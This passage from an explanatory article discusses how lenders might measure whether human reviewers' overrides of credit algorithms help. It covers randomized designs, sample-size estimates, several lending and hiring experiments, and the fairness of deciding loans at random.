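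The same limit applies to trials that vary how much reviewers see. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu about a field experiment in which some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often than others did, but their overrides were more selective and more often correct. Lu says that evaluators and the algorithm working together reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, although the interview doesn't explain how the study identified wrongful rejections. The experiment is evidence that explanations can improve overrides, but it doesn't show that every evaluator who sees an explanation should be free to overrule the algorithm, since Lu found that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

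### Randomizing the right to override

To measure the effect of overrides, a lender could follow the reviewer's decision for a random half of applications and the model's recommendation for the rest, then compare defaults in the two halves. If the lender accepts the same share of applicants in each half, the difference in defaults is Δ, and it doesn't need to estimate any missing outcomes.

This simple version needs many applicants because the reviewer and the model agree on most loans. If the harsh overrides would default at 25%, the reviewer's overall default rate would be 5.9% and the model's 6.7%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 36,000 applicants. But if the reviewer records a decision on every application before learning whether it will count, the lender can compare only the disagreements. It would see outcomes for harsh overrides in one half and lenient overrides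 in the other, and would need only about 8,200 applicants.

The closest real experiment is in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019). It covered 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and use a platform's machine-generated credit limits for their customers. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider that let them raise or lower each limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

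The companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group did. They moved credit between customers without lending more overall, so a difference in caution between the groups doesn't distort the comparison. Their customers' later payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers.

The improvement came only from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, companies with the slider ended up with worse credit risks but larger increases in sales. They may have accepted the extra risk on purpose.

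This is good evidence that discretion can help where the model has little information. It concerns the effect of being allowed to override, not whether any particular override helped. The control group could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Costello and colleagues add that the experiment was fairly short and that trade credit may differ from other lending.

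*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment that compared algorithmic and human underwriting of auto loans at a large lender. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. Underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This is nearly the reverse of the slider result, perhaps because the underwriters had conflicts of interest. The gap was wider near underwriting thresholds where such conflicts were more likely. But the experiment compares two whole processes, so it can't show how well underwriters would do if they started from the algorithm's recommendation.

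More recent studies have examined related questions without randomizing the right to override. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, but human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to record on a form, and less when the officers had conflicts of interest. According to slides on the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), the lender relied on people alone until 2020, on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and on both after that. Differences between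 those periods would also reflect changes in the economy and in who applied for loans, which random assignment would have balanced.

### Is it fair to decide at random?

Cowgill notes that people sometimes regard deliberate randomization by algorithms as taboo or unethical. The objection is strongest when the experiment denies people something they would otherwise have received. If the model's recommendation is final for a randomly chosen half of applications, some people whom a reviewer would have approved will not get loans.

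A lender that only wants to judge overrides doesn't need to reject anybody at random, because it already sees how lenient overrides turn out. It only has to accept some of the applicants whom harsh overrides rejected. Cowgill's experiment worked this way, and the extra interviews didn't take jobs from other candidates because the company made an offer to everyone who passed. If a lender has a fixed budget, though, each test loan may mean turning down someone else.

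Accepting people at random can harm them too. An unsuccessful interview takes up a day of a candidate's time, but a default can damage a borrower's finances for years. Wei points out that the loss from a failed loan can include harm to the borrower's creditworthiness as well as the lender's lost money. Counting that harm raises the repayment rate needed to make a loan worthwhile, so the lender would stop testing sooner. The lender could also limit test loans to small amounts, but it would then learn how people repay small loans, not the ones they applied for.

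The lender will also want to exclude some applicants from the lottery, such as those with forged payslips or those who plainly can't afford the payments. If 10 of the 60 harsh overrides fall into this group and the lender leaves them out of the calculation, the reviewer will look worse than she is. The lender should report the excluded cases separately and show how the result changes if most of them would have defaulted.

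Cowgill's experiment worked partly because candidates and interviewers didn't know about it. The company's database entries suggested that a human screener had picked the candidates who got automatic interviews. Telling everyone that some approvals are random, without revealing which ones, would be more honest and still keep interviewers from treating those candidates differently.

Not running an experiment also has drawbacks, although they are harder to see. If reviewers wrongly reject 50 good applicants out of every 1,000, more of them lose out every month.
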